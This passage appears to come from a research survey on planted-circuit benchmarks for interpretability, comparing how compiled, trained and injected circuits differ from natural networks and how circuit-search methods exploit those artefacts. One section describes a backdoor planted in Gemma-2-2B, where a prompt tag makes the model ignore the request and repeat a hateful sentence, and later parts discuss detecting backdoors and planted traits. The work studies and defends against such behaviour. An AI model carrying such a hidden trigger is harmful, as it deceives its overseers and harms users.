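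Sharing an MLP does not guarantee polysemantic neurons, because an MLP with 256 neurons could use 128 for each of two tasks. Anders and Garriga-Alonso could have forced the circuits onto the same neurons, but they wanted polysemanticity to arise from training. They ran out of time to check whether it did, and describe their published models as "hopefully polysemantic".

Earlier results on polysemanticity give reasons to expect either that tasks will share neurons or that they won't. Each input belongs to only one task, so features of different tasks never occur together and cannot interfere. In the toy model from Lecomte and colleagues, this allowed two features to keep sharing a neuron. But that model also needed a penalty on activations, or noise, to concentrate each feature on a single neuron, and SIIT includes neither. One could settle the question by ablating each neuron separately and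 counting how many matter for more than one task.

### Circuits planted in pretrained models

Another approach is to add a circuit to a language model that already has the training signatures. Researchers have done this in at least three ways, which change the host model to different degrees.

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, fine-tuned GPT-2 large to follow three Tracr programs, which check whether brackets are balanced, count the letter x and add two numbers. Their loss has three parts. The first penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises changes to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. The third penalises the angle, at each layer, between the compiled program's residual stream and a linear projection of GPT-2's.

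The fine-tuned models reached 99.9% on brackets, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition, and their perplexity on Shakespeare rose only slightly, from 569.7 to at most 572.4. The projection makes it possible to read the program's variables from the residual stream. Noise in the projected directions damaged performance much more than noise in random directions, so the model uses these variables.

The programs describe the model less reliably on unfamiliar inputs. On strings three times as long as those in training, accuracy was 98.5% for brackets but 2.8% for counting, and the addition model solved only 0.9% of four-digit sums. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably does not represent the same variables on inputs very different from its training data. The method also fixes which variables appear in the residual stream but not which heads or neurons compute them, so there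 is no known answer against which to check a search over components. Because fine-tuning can change any weight in the host, natural statistics are likely but not guaranteed.

Another method leaves the host's weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a frozen weight matrix $W$. In Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, the adapter's output is

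$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)\big),$$

where $r$ is the number of latents (the entries of the vector $Ax$), $\alpha$ scales the update, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest entries to zero. In the planted-circuit experiment, the host was Gemma-2-2B, and 63 adapters in nine consecutive layers had 64 latents each, of which at most eight were active per token.

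The planted behaviour is a backdoor. When a prompt starts with a certain tag, the model ignores the request and repeats a hateful sentence. To control where this behaviour develops, Masiak and colleagues let tagged training examples update only the first $d$ latents of each adapter, while ordinary examples updated all of them. With $d=8$, the planted set contains 504 of the 4,032 latents. Switching off this set removed the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts, and the same was true for smaller sets.

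Their own circuit search found circuits that lay mostly inside the planted set when $d$ was large. The median share was 98% for $d=8$ and 80% for $d=4$, compared with 12.5% and 6.2% expected by chance. For $d=2$ and $d=1$ it was 39% and 42%, still far above chance. In control models trained without the restriction, the overlap with the same 504 latents was 11%, about chance level.

The circuit must lie within the planted latents, but the planted set does not identify which of them belong to it. With the rest of the adapter switched off, the full planted set reproduced the backdoor in only two of 11 models, although in each of the 11 some subset of it did. Masiak and colleagues think the set includes latents that suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing, and that several equivalent circuits exist. They did not analyse the frozen host's contribution, so the circuit is known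 only within the adapter.

In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), a coding agent writes new attention heads and MLP neurons into the layers of small Qwen and Gemma models. One of these circuits multiplies numbers of up to 20 digits and consists of 100 heads and 6,252 neurons in the first 12 of the host model's 28 layers. Nearly every group of new components has a gate, a factor that is exactly zero unless a certain trigger is present in the residual stream. In 54 of 55 sessions, the agent left all the original weights unchanged, and in the other it changed one matrix very slightly.

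When the gates are closed, the host computes as before. Rivadeneira Quintero combined additions for six reasoning tasks in one model, and its predictions were identical to the original's on 1,023,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. On ordinary text, the combined model should therefore have all the host's activation statistics. When the gates open, hand-written components run alongside natural ones, and some of the hand-written components use 64-bit arithmetic, which language models do not normally use.

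Writing a circuit also doesn't guarantee fully understanding it. The agent's adders solved every test problem with up to 30 digits, but the agent reported that a run of five to eight columns that each sum to 9 can break them, because a carry has to pass through the whole run. Random numbers rarely contain such a run, so a test on random problems would not reveal the limit.

In all three approaches, the host network is natural but the planted part is not. A search method has to separate the circuit from a realistic background, which is harder than finding it in an otherwise empty Tracr network. But the adapter and the written components have peculiarities, such as sparse latents and exact gates, that a circuit learned by gradient descent along with the rest of the model would not have.

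### Signature by signature

The table compares five kinds of planted-circuit model. "Measured" means that someone has published a measurement, "expected" means that the result follows from how the model is built, and "none found" means that a search found no published measurement. The last column describes pretrained hosts, not the circuits planted in them.

| Signature | Tracr | Compressed Tracr | Written by language models | SIIT | Pretrained host |
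|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight histogram | Measured: mostly zeros | Expected: heads and MLPs keep their zeros | Measured: usually over 90% zeros, with exceptions | Measured: close to natural, for one matrix on one task | Expected: natural if the host is frozen |
| Weight spectrum | Expected: a few separate values | Expected: a few separate values | Expected: few non-zero values in sparse networks | None found | Measured in similar models: often heavy-tailed |
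| Massive activations | Expected: absent | Expected: absent | None found | None found | Measured: present in Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Norm growth across layers | Expected: slight | Expected: slight | None found | None found | Measured: 7.7% per layer in Gemma-2-2B |
| Polysemantic neurons | Expected: absent | Measured: superposition in the residual stream. None found for neurons | Measured: absent in one game network | None found, even for shared MLPs | Measured: present in GPT-2 |

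The Tracr entries are based on programs like `frac_prevs`, whose variables stay between 0 and 1. Other programs could produce much larger activations. For example, one TracrBench task replaces each number with its factorial. A program that stored the result as a single number would put 5,040 in the residual stream for an input of 7. The ratio of the largest activation to the median would then resemble that of a massive activation, although the value would vary with the input instead of staying constant.

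Lindner and colleagues compressed Tracr models using a loss that pushes each layer's output towards the original model's, so activations should remain small and norms should grow little. Some compressed models, such as the sorting model, still depart from the original computation, so predictions based on the original program could be wrong for them.

The networks that language models write are unlike trained ones because their weights are easier to interpret, as Goworek and colleagues demonstrated with GPT-6 Astra's Breakout network. They asked two language models to translate the network into Python by reading its weights, without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both also assigned a single job to each of the six first-layer neurons in use, matching the design that Astra had described. With only six neurons in use, the working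 part of the first weight matrix has at most six non-zero singular values. Goworek and colleagues suggest that written networks could become useful test cases if language models learn to write weights that look more like trained ones.

Some networks are too small to show certain training signatures. Mehta and colleagues found that their agent spent most of its effort shrinking networks that already worked. The smallest networks with perfect accuracy on algorithmic tasks had a median of 166 parameters when Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them, compared with 41,600 for Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Haiku 5.5. A network with 166 parameters has far too few eigenvalues to show a heavy tail, however it was made.

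The SIIT column has the most gaps. If the name-completion model follows the same rule for MLP width as the others, its MLP matrices are 64 by 256, large enough to detect outliers but too small to estimate a tail exponent reliably.

Massive activations are unlikely in networks as small as the SIIT ones, since even the smallest Pythia model fell short of the usual threshold. If SIIT networks lack them, that would not make the networks unrealistic for their size, but it would mean the networks can't be used to test how well a method handles massive activations.

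Weight norms are more likely to grow during training, because SIIT uses Adam and most of the tasks use cross-entropy loss and have exact answers. Whether the residual stream grows from layer to layer is harder to predict, because most of the published models have only a few layers.

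## Can interpretability methods exploit the artefacts of planted circuits?

A method exploits an artefact if it uses the artefact to find the planted circuit, whether or not its designers intended this. An artefact can also make a method perform worse, so that it ranks lower on the benchmark than it would on natural models.

### Reading the program out of Tracr weights

The clearest case of dependence on compiled weights is the decompiler in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024), which was trained to turn Tracr networks back into RASP code. Thurnherr and Riesen generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one. The decompiler is an encoder-decoder transformer modelled on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Each weight matrix of the compiled network becomes one input token, made up of the flattened matrix and a few numbers for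 its shape, position and function.

On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced just over 30% exactly when it predicted each token from the correct preceding code. When it built on its own output instead, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its programs computed the same function as the original. The 73% is less impressive than it looks because random programs often compute the same function. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, and about 5% were exact duplicates. The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, so some may have appeared in both sets.

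The decompiler was trained only on weights compiled by Tracr, so it can learn Tracr's conventions, such as exact zeros and a separate dimension for each value. Thurnherr and Riesen did not test it on trained networks, whose weights they describe as dense, unstructured and very different from Tracr's. They suggest compressed Tracr models as a next step. The decompiler also has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. It therefore almost certainly depends on Tracr's format, although nobody has measured how much accuracy it would lose on other weights. A trained network may not have a short RASP program to recover.

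### How circuit searches use clean separation

Most benchmark results are about circuit searches. ACDC, the threshold-based search, works backwards from the output and tests one connection at a time. Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn a mask that keeps or removes each component, with a penalty that favours small circuits. An edgewise version masks connections instead of components.

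Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effect of every replacement at once. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, its score is

$$(a_u-a'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original input and on another input, $a_v$ is the input of $v$, and $m$ measures performance. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

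Gupta and colleagues score these methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recovery gives 1. ACDC scored at least as high on Tracr models as on SIIT models in all but five tasks, and in almost all tasks when they scored components instead of connections. This fits the idea that exact zeros make a circuit easier to find. But the SIIT models usually have more attention heads, which gives the search more ways to go wrong, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the zeros.

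SIIT models have a different artefact that a search can use, a wide gap between the effects of components inside and outside the circuit. In the name-completion model, swapping a component of the planted circuit changed between 48% and 100% of the answers, and swapping one outside it changed at most 0.1%. Any threshold between 0.1% and 48% would recover the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues made the same measurement on GPT-2 small, using a well-known circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Swapping a component in that circuit changed 2.8% of the answers on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it. Swapping the first MLP, which the published circuit leaves out, changed 99.9% of the answers. Some outside components had larger effects than some inside ones, so no threshold on this scale would separate the published circuit from the rest. In SIIT models, the strictness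 loss creates the gap by pushing the effect of every outside component towards zero, so a threshold method may do well on them partly because of how SIIT trains them.

Exact zeros also produce ties. Many components of a Tracr model have exactly zero effect, so a search that keeps a fixed number of components needs a rule for choosing among them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits from dense and weight-sparse versions of a transformer that predicts steps in proofs. The circuits shared many attention heads when a fixed rule picked the top ten, but far fewer when they broke ties at random. On a compiled model, a fixed rule could raise or lower a method's score for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

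### Small gradients and method rankings

On the 16 main InterpBench models, ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with edgewise SP close behind. Node SP did clearly worse, and EAP was last. Gupta and colleagues report a 0.91 chance that a random ACDC score beats a random EAP score, where 0.5 would mean the two methods were equally good. The chance was 0.74 against node SP, 0.56 against EAP-IG and 0.54 against edgewise SP. Earlier tests on a handful of circuits had found ACDC and node SP about equally good.

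The difference between ACDC and node SP had a p-value of about 0.0004. Gupta and colleagues say they used an unpaired test, but a p-value this small fits a paired test, which compares the two methods task by task. An unpaired test with 16 tasks and an effect size of 0.74 would give a p-value of about 0.02, so the difference is significant either way.

Gupta and colleagues found that the SIIT models had very small gradients. They suspect that this comes from training the models until they agreed with the program on 100% of swaps, and that the small gradients explain why EAP and SP did badly. ACDC does not use gradients, so it would be unaffected.

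A two-answer example shows how this could happen. If the right answer's logit is ahead by $g$, the cross-entropy loss $\log(1+e^{-g})$ has a slope of size $1/(1+e^{g})$. Suppose $g$ is 10 on the original input and replacing one signal changes it to −10. The loss then rises by exactly 10. EAP multiplies the change of 20 in $g$ by the slope at the starting point alone, 0.000045, and estimates a rise of 0.0009, so a decisive connection looks irrelevant.

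Averaging the slope over several points solves the problem. At gaps of 10, 6, 2, −2, −6 and −10, the slope's magnitude is about 0.000, 0.002, 0.119, 0.881, 0.998 and 1.000. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 20 gives the correct answer, 10. This would explain why EAP-IG did as well as ACDC on the same models.

Small gradients are a plausible but untested explanation for EAP's result, and a doubtful one for node SP's. Edgewise SP also learns its mask from gradients, yet it scored nearly as well as ACDC. Part of node SP's deficit may come from the scoring, because Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as part of its circuit if the method kept the components at both ends. If the true circuit runs from A to B to C and node SP correctly keeps all three components, this rule also adds the direct connection from A to C, which counts as a mistake.

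### Rankings on planted and natural models

*MIB* allows a more direct comparison because it applies the same search methods to a planted name-completion model and to natural models that complete the same kind of sentence. On the planted model, the score is AUROC against the known connections. A natural model has no known circuit, so the score there is based on faithfulness, the share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit preserves when interchange interventions replace everything outside it. *MIB* measures faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The score is the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best.

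| Search method | Planted model (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, interchange | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP, learned replacement values | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
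| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Attribution patching of neurons, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Information flow routes, no interventions | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Uniform gradient sampling, a learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching, which measures the effect of each replacement instead of estimating it, did worse than random on the planted model but better than every other method on GPT-2. *MIB* suggests that exact patching may have done poorly because it is slow and was run on fewer examples. Measuring connections one at a time may also fail to predict what happens when many change together. Neither possibility explains why exact patching did poorly on the planted model and Qwen but not on GPT-2.

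The ten methods' ranking on the planted model has a Spearman correlation of −0.08 with their ranking on GPT-2 and 0.62 with their ranking on Qwen, where 1 means the same order. Both the planted model and Qwen look like poor guides to GPT-2, as the rankings on Qwen and GPT-2 have a correlation of only 0.31. None of the three correlations reaches the roughly 0.65 needed for significance at the 5% level with ten methods. Since the natural models also disagree with each other, at least part of the disagreement between planted and natural models is not specific to planting.

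EAP did about as well as EAP-IG on this planted model, unlike on the InterpBench models. The performance measure may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues used cross-entropy for classification tasks, and its gradient vanishes when the model is confident. *MIB* uses the difference between two logits, whose gradient does not vanish in this way. If so, EAP's low ranking on InterpBench depends on the choice of performance measure as well as on how the models were trained.

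Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) compared four search methods on ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in natural language models. They ran each method up to 30 times per task with different random seeds and made every circuit the same size as a reference circuit. The reference is the planted circuit on InterpBench and a published circuit on the natural tasks. The table shows the percentage of answers that each circuit reproduced on new prompts when interchange interventions replaced everything outside it. When the task is to complete a range of years, an answer counts if the second year is later than the first.

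| Circuit found by | InterpBench (average of ten tasks) | Name completion | Year ranges | Python documentation | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 86.7 | 90.5 | 95.8 | 27.9 | 84.3 |
| EAP-IG | 99.9 | 98.1 | 99.7 | 34.5 | 83.0 |
| ACDC | 97.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 36.0 | 85.5 |
| Edgewise SP | 98.2 | 85.6 | 99.8 | 37.2 | 33.1 |
| Reference circuit | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 34.0 | 87.7 |

EAP-IG is the best method on InterpBench, but on the natural tasks it comes first only for name completion. Edgewise SP is second on InterpBench but fails on acronyms. EAP has a low average on InterpBench because it scores 59% and 26% on two tasks; it averages 98% on the other eight. All ten tasks come from the 69 models that Gupta and colleagues added later with different optimiser settings, so the results don't show whether small gradients hurt EAP on the original 16 models.

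EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat the planted circuit at reproducing the model's answers on all ten InterpBench tasks. AUROC measures whether a method finds the planted connections, and a behavioural score measures whether the circuit it finds reproduces the model's answers, so a method can do well on one and less well on the other.

### Training and scoring with the same intervention

SIIT trains networks with interchange interventions, so a method that also uses them to search for circuits tests the network under its training conditions. Repeating the search with other kinds of ablation shows how much the result depends on this overlap.

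When Gupta and colleagues replaced one component at a time with its average, components outside the planted circuit had as little effect as under interchange interventions. But when they set components to zero instead, the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers in the model that tracks the balance of opening and closing brackets, and one component changed all of them.

The spam detector is an even clearer example. Interchange interventions on its planted component change every answer and mean ablation changes 22%, but setting the component to zero changes none. Setting a component outside the circuit to zero changes 10% of the answers. A search using zero ablation would therefore discard the planted component and keep the one outside the circuit.

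These failures follow from the strictness loss, which penalises an outside component only if swapping its value between inputs changes the answer. A component that always adds the same constant is not penalised, even if the rest of the network depends on that constant. Mean ablation keeps the constant, while zero ablation removes it. Gupta and colleagues accept that the zero-ablation results may mean the planted circuits are not entirely true, but they point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

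A more demanding test keeps the planted circuit and ablates everything else at once. On the 14 main tasks with categorical answers, average accuracy was 86% under mean ablation and 80% under zero ablation. The model that copies its input unchanged fell to 63% under both. Accuracy may drop because replacing many components at once can push activations outside their normal range, which also happens in natural models. Some components outside the circuit may also back each other up, which the one-at-a-time swaps used to train the main models could miss.

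For `frac_prevs`, which Gupta and colleagues call case 3, the planted circuit alone gives roughly the right fraction but not the precise one. With everything outside the circuit set to its average value, none of the model's answers were within 0.05 of the original, about 29% were within 0.1, 84% within 0.25 and 99% within 0.5. The correct outputs lie between 0 and 1, so a model that always answered 0.5 would be within 0.5 of every correct answer. The 99% is therefore no evidence that the circuit works, and even a tolerance of 0.25 is generous.

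On natural models, a method can score better when its search uses the same intervention as the evaluation. In GPT-2, EAP scored 0.03 with interchange interventions and 0.28 with mean ablation (lower is better), and *MIB* attributes this kind of difference partly to the evaluation also using interchange interventions. On the planted model, where the score counts known connections, mean ablation did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73, higher is better). Scoring against a known circuit therefore removes one source of bias, although this evidence comes from a single model and SIIT still defines the known circuit through interchange interventions.

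Geng and colleagues give the best evidence that a planted model can make an ablation method look safer than it is. They swapped some components of each reference circuit for others, keeping its size the same, and compared the altered circuit with the original. They call it a misranking when the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduces the model's answers less well on new prompts. Averaging their rates over tasks gives the following percentages of misranked pairs.

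| Ablation used for the faithfulness score | Ten InterpBench tasks | Four natural tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Mean | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Zero | 30.6% | 23.7% |

Mean ablation looks nearly as reliable as an interchange intervention on InterpBench, but it picks the wrong circuit three times as often on the natural tasks. SIIT could easily produce this difference, because it lets components outside the circuit affect the output only through constants, which mean ablation preserves. Someone who relied on InterpBench alone to choose an ablation method could reasonably pick mean ablation and then make many more mistakes on a natural model.

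This evidence is limited because the two groups differ in model size and task as well as in training, and there are only four natural tasks. The comparison on new prompts also uses interchange interventions, which favours scores based on them. Even so, among circuits that the four search methods found, interchange interventions misranked 18.0% of pairs on the natural tasks, compared with 8.7% on InterpBench.

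Geng and colleagues traced many of these errors to the replaced signals. A circuit's components still receive input from the rest of the network, so replacing that input can change how they behave. The researchers restored some of the original signals for 100 misranked pairs, without changing either circuit. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, 47 of 50 on InterpBench and 49 of 50 on the natural tasks. Planted and natural models therefore share the problem, even if it occurs less often in planted ones.

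### Clues to where the weights came from

A method that reads raw weights may recognise the training recipe instead of the computation. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers as text, about 125,000 numbers each. The model had no tools and did not see the dataset or class names.

Opus was good at inferring how a network had started and how long it had trained. It correctly estimated that one network had taken about three training steps. The classifiers keep running averages of how much each channel's activations vary. In PyTorch, the software Ahmed used, such an average starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so after three steps the average for a channel that barely varies is close to $0.9^3=0.729$.

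Opus also correctly inferred that some images were greyscale, although the prompt described them as colour. Each first-layer neuron has 27 incoming weights, one for each colour channel at each position in a 3 × 3 patch. PyTorch draws their starting values from between $-1/\sqrt{27}$ and $1/\sqrt{27}$, so any two start at most 0.385 apart. Greyscale images give the three channel weights at each position the same updates, so the differences between them never exceed this limit. Opus found no differences above it. But two networks trained on colour photographs of food also stayed below the limit, so this was weaker evidence than Opus assumed.

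Opus was much worse at saying what the networks did. It mistook Japanese characters for handwritten digits, and a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier, labelling its output for trees "frog". It correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of animal and vehicle photographs. When Ahmed changed the order of one CIFAR-10 network's outputs, Opus still found which outputs belonged together, but it got the classes wrong in all nine pairs it interpreted because it assumed the classes were in their usual order. Most of these tests were single runs, and a model with a calculator might do better.

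Planted-circuit models offer similar shortcuts. A language model familiar with the Tracr paper would recognise a Tracr-compiled network by its attention scores of 100 and its exact zeros. The programs behind InterpBench are public, so a language model could recognise a task and recall the program. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* leaves out the name-completion circuit because agents might remember published accounts of it. Agents might also recall the other 84 circuits, but no experiment has shown this.

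The same benchmark has a simpler shortcut. Agents give each of its 163 components one of five labels. The number of attention heads (43) equals the number of components whose correct label is "aggregator" (32) or "router" (11). The number of MLPs (120) equals the number whose correct label is "mapper" (72), "combiner" (33) or "indicator" (15). These totals suggest that a component's type narrows down its label. If so, calling every attention head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would be right 64% of the time, without using any weights or activations. The four agents were right 67% to 79% of the time.

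The agents also described up to 83% of the tasks correctly, but they received five examples of each model's inputs and outputs. Someone could guess many of the tasks, such as adding 1 to every number, from the examples alone. Giving agents the examples without the network would show how much the circuit contributes. The agents had some success with a natural model, Llama-3-8B. The best agent correctly explained eight of ten components in a published circuit for adding three numbers, though it may have seen the published explanation during training.

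Other fields routinely use simple baselines like this. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (Alvi and Arróyave, 2026) compared networks written by language models with rules that need no training data. A textbook rule already ranked crystals perfectly by heat capacity, so the written networks' success on that property was not evidence of special skill. The written networks did beat the simple rules on other properties. The language models were less successful at reading and editing trained networks than at writing new ones.

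Models with planted behaviour can carry traces of their training too. In 2025, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues examined 33 language models that researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow topic to give them a known trait. They measured how the fine-tuning had changed the activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding this difference to a model's activations made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. An auditing method that succeeds on such models may therefore be detecting narrow fine-tuning, and could miss the same trait in a model that acquired it during ordinary training.

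Greg Fields and colleagues found in 2021 that when an image classifier has a backdoor, the final-layer weights for the class the backdoor produces often stand out from those for the other classes. A detector could flag such a network by checking one matrix, without learning what triggers the backdoor. A benchmark that uses one training method for every backdoor cannot test whether this check works on backdoors made with other methods.

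### Does failure on a planted model predict failure elsewhere?

Gupta and colleagues defend InterpBench as a worst-case test. They argue that its models are tiny and perform one task each, so a method that can't find the circuit there will not give faithful results on a large language model. On this view, the benchmark can rule out a method even though its models are unrealistic, but success on it is weak evidence that the method works on large models.

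A method that fails on planted models should also fail on natural ones if the planted models are easier in every way that matters to the method. They often are, since the circuit is small, the components outside it have little effect, and the network does nothing else. For example, zero ablation often ranked the wrong circuit above the right one on both InterpBench and the natural tasks.

EAP is a counterexample to the floor argument, under which its last place on the 16 main InterpBench models would be a reason to drop it. On name completion in natural models, *MIB* reports the same score for EAP and EAP-IG in GPT-2 (0.03) and nearly the same in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. EAP was clearly worse only in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, EAP reproduced 26% of the answers on one InterpBench task, but 90% on name completion in a natural model and 96% on year ranges.

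If small gradients caused EAP's failure, planted models were harder for it than natural ones in that respect, because the tiny networks were trained until they were certain of every answer, which ordinary text does not allow. Small gradients are only a suspected cause, and the natural scores measure whether a circuit preserves the output, not whether it is the right circuit. Still, the ranking shows that a low place on InterpBench does not reliably predict a low place elsewhere.

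A failure on a planted model is therefore a good reason to reject a method only if the cause of the failure also exists in natural models. For EAP, one could check this by retraining the same planted circuits with a limit on the network's confidence, or by scoring the existing models with logit differences. If EAP then did better, the original failure would reflect the models or the scoring more than EAP's ability to find circuits.

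## How can the realism of a planted-circuit model be tested?

Matching trained networks on one statistic is weak evidence that a planted-circuit model is realistic. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so a benchmark maker could choose the set whose statistics look most natural without making the computation any less artificial.

### Same function, different statistics

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. For a neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $v$, this means that

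$$\frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w\cdot x+c\,b)=v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b).$$

Suppose two neurons without biases have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights of 1. For the input (2, 3), their activations are 2 and 3, and the output is 5. If the first neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight is divided by 10, the activations become 20 and 3, but the output is still 0.1 × 20 + 3 = 5. The norm of the incoming weight matrix rises from 1.4 to 10, its squared singular values change from 1 and 1 to 100 and 1, and its histogram now includes a 10.

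Here the scale factors are the singular values, as they are whenever the neurons' incoming weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A benchmark maker could give such a layer a heavy-tailed spectrum without any training by drawing the factors from a power law.

Rescaling can't disguise a Tracr model, because it changes neither the exact zeros nor the rank of any matrix.

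Rescaling can also be detected from the weights. Because the loss is the same for every $c$, the dot product of the incoming weights and bias with their gradient equals the dot product of the outgoing weights with theirs. Gradient descent with very small steps therefore keeps the squared norm of the incoming weights and bias minus that of the outgoing weights constant. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys conserved quantities of this kind. Real training uses larger steps and weight decay, so the difference changes, but a neuron whose incoming weights are 100 times larger than its outgoing ones would still look suspicious.

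Such a network would also respond differently to further training. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 makes the gradient of the incoming weights 10 times smaller. Relative to their size, the incoming weights then change 100 times less per step of gradient descent, and the outgoing weights change 100 times more. *Path-SGD* (2015) reports an experiment on handwritten digits in which SGD did far worse when the starting weights were unbalanced in this way.

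Attention heads allow a much larger family of changes. A head's score for two residual stream vectors $x$ and $y$ is proportional to $xW_QW_K^{\top}y^{\top}$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key weights. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$(W_QG)\,(W_KG^{-\top})^{\top}=W_Q\,G\,G^{-1}\,W_K^{\top}=W_QW_K^{\top},$$

so the new weights give the same scores. The value and output weights can change in the same way. For attention layers in which groups of heads share keys and values, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, once corresponding heads are paired up, these changes of basis account for every equivalent set of weights. The proof assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that the heads differ from each other.

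A change of basis alters the norms and principal components of queries and keys, as well as the angles between them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys similar to others could therefore discard different tokens in two copies of a model that compute the same function.

A realism check can use quantities that no change of basis affects, such as the singular values of the whole product $W_QW_K^{\top}$. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, constructs another such quantity, $\rho$, for models with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions and so limits the possible changes of basis. The number $\rho$ measures how much a head's score matrix changes with the distance between two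 tokens, relative to its size at distance zero.

In four language models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with low $\rho$ were more likely to be induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it (Spearman correlations from −0.55 to −0.74). Comparing $\rho$ in planted and natural models would be harder to game than comparing histograms. But two heads can have the same $\rho$ and attend to different things, so even a perfect match would not show that the models compute in the same way.

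### Training a classifier to recognise planted models

A researcher can also use many statistics at once by training a classifier to separate planted models from natural ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the method for any two collections of data. The researcher labels each item with its collection, shuffles the items, trains a classifier on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both collections come from the same distribution, no classifier can beat guessing, and the number of correct answers among $n$ held-out items follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2.

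Suppose someone trains 200 planted and 200 natural models on one task, each from a different random start, and holds back 100 of the 400 to test a classifier. Guessing would label about 50 of the 100 correctly, with a standard deviation of 5. It would get 59 or more right only 4.4% of the time, so a classifier that gets 59 right would show a detectable difference between planted and natural models at the usual 5% level.

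Whether the test finds a real difference depends on $n$ and on the classifier's true accuracy. If that accuracy is $1/2+\varepsilon$, the chance of detection at the 5% level is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}-0.82}{\sqrt{1/4-\varepsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $z$. The exact binomial values for three sizes of held-out set are:

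| Held-out models | Correct answers needed | Chance of detection if true accuracy is 60% | Chance of detection if true accuracy is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | 99% |
| 400 | 217 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Each model counts as one item, even if it is cut into thousands of pieces, because all the pieces come from the same random start and training run. InterpBench has only one planted model per task, so the test would require training many more. At the training times Gupta and colleagues report, 200 planted models would take 200 to 1,600 hours on one GPU.

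Accuracy counts a confident correct answer the same as a lucky one, which discards information that would help with so few items. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead bases its test on the classifier's estimated probabilities, which approximates the likelihood ratio between the two collections.

Earlier work on ordinary trained networks suggests that weights contain many traces of how a network was made, which a classifier could detect. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen datasets, optimisers, activation functions and other settings, then trained further classifiers to recover these settings from the weights. For networks with a fixed architecture of 92,868 weights, every setting tested except batch size was fairly predictable.

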